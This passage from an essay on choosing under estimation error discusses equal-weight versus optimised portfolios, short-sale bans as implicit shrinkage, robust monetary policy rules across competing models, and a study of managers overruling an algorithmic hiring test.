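The method with the best Sharpe ratios ignored expected returns, banned short sales and chose the portfolio with the lowest estimated variance. But its advantage over equal division was not statistically significant in any of the seven data sets. Returns are so noisy that a real advantage could easily go undetected, so this doesn't show that equal division is just as good. DeMiguel and colleagues propose equal division as a benchmark that more sophisticated methods should have to beat, not as a strategy they recommend.

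### Why a mistaken ban can help

In the two-asset example, the ban on short sales is harmless because the best portfolio doesn't contain any. But Green and Hollifield argued in 1992 that when one common factor drives most returns, the best portfolios may contain large short positions even if the investor makes no estimation errors. A ban should then worsen results, yet in practice it often improved them. *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios* (Jagannathan and Ma, 2003) explains why a ban can help even when the best portfolio contains short positions.

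Suppose an investor wants the least risky combination of two assets. Asset A has a standard deviation of 20%, asset B has one of 25%, and their correlation is 0.9. The best portfolio includes a short position in B worth 40% of her money, because that position tends to offset part of A's gains and losses. A ban on short sales is therefore wrong in this case, since it excludes the best portfolio and leaves her with A alone. The table shows what happens if she knows the standard deviations but has to estimate the correlation.

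| Estimated correlation | Chosen weight on B | True standard deviation | With short sales banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | −14% | 19.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.90 (correct) | −40% | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| 0.95 | −100% | 20.6% | 20.0% |
| 0.97 | −155% | 23.3% | 20.0% |

The ban on short positions raises her risk by half a percentage point if her estimate is right, and lowers it by more than three points if she estimates the correlation at 0.97. With only two assets she might well do better without the ban, since it helps only if her estimate is above about 0.94. But with 50 assets she must estimate 1,225 correlations, and an optimiser will build its largest short positions on the estimates that are most wrong.

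Jagannathan and Ma proved that banning short sales is equivalent to changing the estimates and then optimising without the ban. *A Note on “Risk reduction in large portfolios”*, by Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang, restates this result and corrects the proof of a different proposition. In the example with an estimated correlation of 0.95, the estimated covariance is 0.95 × 20 × 25 = 475, and the ban has the same effect as lowering it to 400. The true covariance is 450, so 400 is less accurate than the original estimate. It still leads to a safer portfolio, because a covariance that is too low makes the investor short too little, while one that is too high can make her short far too much.

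The ban therefore works as a kind of shrinkage that doesn't require a prior. Jagannathan and Ma found that with the ban in place, simple estimates of how assets move together did as well as estimates from factor models, shrinkage or daily data. This is good evidence that a constraint can substitute for a better value model when the goal is to reduce risk, but weaker evidence for portfolios chosen for their expected returns.

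### The case for optimising

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argues that equal division does better than optimised portfolios only because researchers give the optimiser bad estimates. Averages over a short rolling period often produce implausible expected returns. For example, an investor who used five years of data ending in a stock market crash might conclude that shares will keep losing money. Kritzman and colleagues report that with longer samples, or even with naive but plausible inputs, optimised portfolios usually do better than equal division.

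This fits the finding that errors in expected returns cause most of the loss in performance, and DeMiguel and colleagues also conclude that researchers should work harder on estimating those returns. But short samples of returns can't be the whole explanation, because the methods that ignore expected returns did not significantly beat equal division either.

In a 2025 restatement on the website of State Street, a financial firm, Kritzman and colleagues object that the case for equal division implies that information about returns, risks and correlations is useless. I think this objection goes too far, because an estimate can contain some information and still do harm if the investor relies on it completely. She can also rely on it partly. *On the Combination of Naive and Mean-Variance Portfolio Strategies* (Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins, 2023) studies how to combine an equally weighted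 portfolio with an optimised one.

Simulations by DeMiguel and colleagues suggest that optimisation does best when the investor has a long history of data, the best portfolio is much better than equal division, and there are few assets. Platanakis, Sutcliffe and Ye (2020) found a similar pattern in *Horses for Courses*. Large investors usually split their money between broad classes of assets, then choose individual stocks within each class. Using mean-variance optimisation for the first decision and equal division for the second beat the other combinations for US, Japanese, British and international shares.

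Claims that a new method beats equal division also need some caution, because researchers can choose which methods and data sets to report. Li therefore retests 13 methods that earlier studies had claimed were better, and combines each method's results across many data sets. The optimizer's curse may also apply here, since a method that looks best on a few data sets was probably lucky on them.

### Interest rates in competing models

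Central banks raise interest rates to slow the economy and reduce inflation, and lower them to do the opposite. They can't rerun the economy under different policies, so economists compare policies in models. The question is what happens if the central bank chooses the best policy for the wrong model.

Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty*, used four models to test simple rules that adjust the interest rate from its previous level in response to inflation and output. A rule of this kind that did well in one model was close to the best available in each of the others. More complicated rules could do better in one model, but typically did poorly in the other three.

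The economist Thomas Sargent suspected that these results might mainly reflect how similar the models were. *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models* (Levin and Williams, 2003) therefore uses three models with different assumptions about how people form expectations. Spending and prices depend on what people expect to happen in the forward-looking model, only on the past in the backward-looking model, and on both in the third.

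Levin and Williams measured the cost of a policy by how much it lets the economy fluctuate:

cost = Var(inflation) + λ × Var(output gap) + φ × Var(change in the interest rate)

The output gap is how far output is from its sustainable level, and λ and φ are the weights that the central bank gives to stable output and stable interest rates. For each model they found the optimal policy. They also found the best simple rule, which sets the interest rate i from the previous quarter's rate, average inflation π over the past year and the output gap y:

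i = ρ × (previous i) + (1 − ρ)π + απ + βy

The table shows how much higher each policy's cost is than that of the optimal policy for the model in which it was tested, when λ is 1 and φ is 0.5. For comparison, the cost in the 1970s was about 125% higher than in the 1990s.

| Policy | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the forward-looking model | 0% | 84% | Unstable |
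| Optimal for the mixed model | 144% | 0% | 68% |
| Optimal for the backward-looking model | 49% | 32% | 0% |
| Simple rule tuned to the forward-looking model | 4% | 48% | Unstable |
| Simple rule tuned to the mixed model | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| Simple rule tuned to the backward-looking model | 50% | 32% | 1% |
| Simple rule tuned to all three | 26% | 15% | 12% |

A policy that is optimal in one model can be disastrous in another, and so can a simple rule. In the backward-looking model, the simple rule tuned to the mixed model did much worse than the fully optimal policy for the mixed model.

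The trouble comes mainly from ρ, the weight on the previous interest rate. In the simple rule tuned to the forward-looking model, ρ is 1.5, so unless inflation and output respond, a rate that is 1 point too high becomes 1.5 points too high in the next quarter and 5 points too high after a year. People in that model foresee this and change their behaviour at once, so the bank rarely has to move the rate that far. People in the backward-looking model don't look ahead, and policy takes much longer to affect them. By the time they respond, the bank has already moved the rate too far, and the economy swings further each time.

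Levin and Williams got good results by choosing the simple rule with the lowest average loss across all three models. The rule gives the previous interest rate a weight (ρ) of 0.6, and its loss is on average 17% above the lowest achievable. Adding three more variables left this gap at 17%, but removing the previous interest rate widened it to 30%, so a rule can also be too simple.

They then tested the rule in five models they hadn't used to choose it. Its results were 5% to 52% worse than the optimum. They call this performance reasonable but not stellar.

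This evidence supports simple rules less than it may seem to. Minimising average loss across several models is still maximising expected value, with a value model that covers more possibilities. The improvement comes from allowing for the chance that any one model might be wrong. Simplicity helps by limiting how closely a policy can fit the peculiarities of one model, but it didn't protect the bank when the bank tuned a simple rule to the wrong model.

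A compromise between models also works only if some rule performs acceptably in all of them. Levin and Williams found such a rule when the central bank cared about both inflation and output, with average losses 14% to 24% above the optimum depending on the weights. The loss curves in this case are fairly flat around their lowest points, so a rule can sit between the models' optimal policies without losing much. Levin and Williams call this fault tolerance, and it is another example of the flat maximum. When the bank cared only about inflation and steady interest rates, the best compromise rule was 57% to 75% worse than the optimum on average. The optimal policy then hardly responds to the output gap in the forward-looking model but responds strongly in the backward-looking one, and losses rise steeply on either side of each optimum.

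Choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case loss worked less well than averaging. With the weights in the table, the chosen rule's loss in the backward-looking model was 89% above the optimum. The mixed model has high losses under any policy, so a bank that tries to reduce the highest loss focuses mainly on that model, even where it could avoid much larger mistakes in another.

All of these results come from models that assume the central bank can measure the output gap accurately. Levin and Williams note that estimates of the gap tend to be poor in practice, especially those available when the bank has to decide. The results also assume that the bank never learns which model is closer to the truth. A bank that could learn this would have a better reason to tune its policy to that model.

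### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (working paper 2015, revised 2017, published 2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced the same test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or answering calls. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm based on the performance of earlier workers rated them green (best), yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

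Hoffman and colleagues measured success mainly by how long workers stayed, because half of them left within 99 days and firms paid for several weeks of training. The data cover about 266,000 hires, 91,000 of them made after the test was introduced. The firms introduced it at different times in different locations, so the researchers could compare locations with and without it. Workers stayed about 25% longer with the test.

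That compares managers who have the test with managers who don't, so it shows that the test is informative. To find out whether managers improve on the test, Hoffman and colleagues counted exceptions, which are pairs of applicants where the manager hires the lower-rated one (yellow over green, or red over yellow or green) and leaves the other unhired. The exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the largest number possible. Suppose 10 green, 5 yellow and 5 red applicants compete for 4 jobs, and the manager hires 3 greens and 1 yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of 7 greens, which makes 7 exceptions. The most she could have made is 60, by hiring 4 reds ahead of all 15 greens and yellows, so her rate is 7/60, or about 12%.

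The average rate was 22%. Hiring at random from a pool of typical size and composition would give about 32%, so managers were following the test only loosely.

If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful that the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. They hired worse ones. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, a rate one standard deviation higher went with workers staying about 6% less time. The benefit of the test was also smaller where managers made more exceptions. By the main estimates, it lengthened stays by about 45% at locations one standard deviation below the average exception rate, and by about 9% at locations one standard deviation above it. (One sentence in the paper has this comparison the wrong way round.)

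Hoffman and colleagues also compared workers hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants whom the manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than yellows hired as exceptions, although this estimate is imprecise. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than reds hired as exceptions, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than those reds.

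Heiner's condition was not especially hard for these managers to meet, because it is demanding mainly when good exceptions are rare. Among workers who had left, greens had stayed on average only 12 days (11%) longer than yellows. If the lengths of stay followed an exponential distribution, a randomly chosen yellow would outlast a randomly chosen green 47% of the time. Good exceptions would then be very common, and to meet the condition a manager would need to be only about 1.2 times as likely to make an exception when it was right as when it was wrong. The results suggest that many managers fell short of even that, perhaps because they preferred certain applicants for reasons unrelated to the job, or were too confident in their own impressions.

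A manager might accept shorter stays to get more productive workers. Hoffman and colleagues checked this using data on hourly output for about 62,000 workers at six of the firms, and found no sign that exceptions raised output. Their estimates rule out more than a very small gain.

The study was observational, and its biggest weakness is that the data don't include job offers. A manager who hires a yellow because every green turned her down therefore appears to have chosen to make an exception. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely, but they couldn't rule it out. Some managers might also keep getting weaker greens than their colleagues, for reasons that don't show up in the ratings.

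No firm in the study forbade exceptions. Comparing managers who make many exceptions with those who make few can't show that the best number is zero, because those few exceptions might be good ones. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could restrict the managers who make the most exceptions, or give them more feedback on how their hires turn out. They warn that limits could demoralise managers and would be a mistake for those whose judgement really is more accurate than the test.

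Managers who followed the test would still pick the applicant with the highest estimate, but the estimate would come from an algorithm fitted to thousands of past workers. The study is therefore stronger evidence for using a better value model than for giving up on maximising. It resembles the studies in which Dawes found that simple formulas predicted students' grades better than people did.

Human judgement may do better in more complex work. Hoffman and colleagues cite research by Li and Agha, who found that expert reviewers of scientific proposals had useful information that CVs and other quantitative measures missed. The hiring managers Hoffman and colleagues studied were judging people for simple, solitary tasks and usually didn't supervise them afterwards, so they had little special knowledge and few chances to discover their mistakes.
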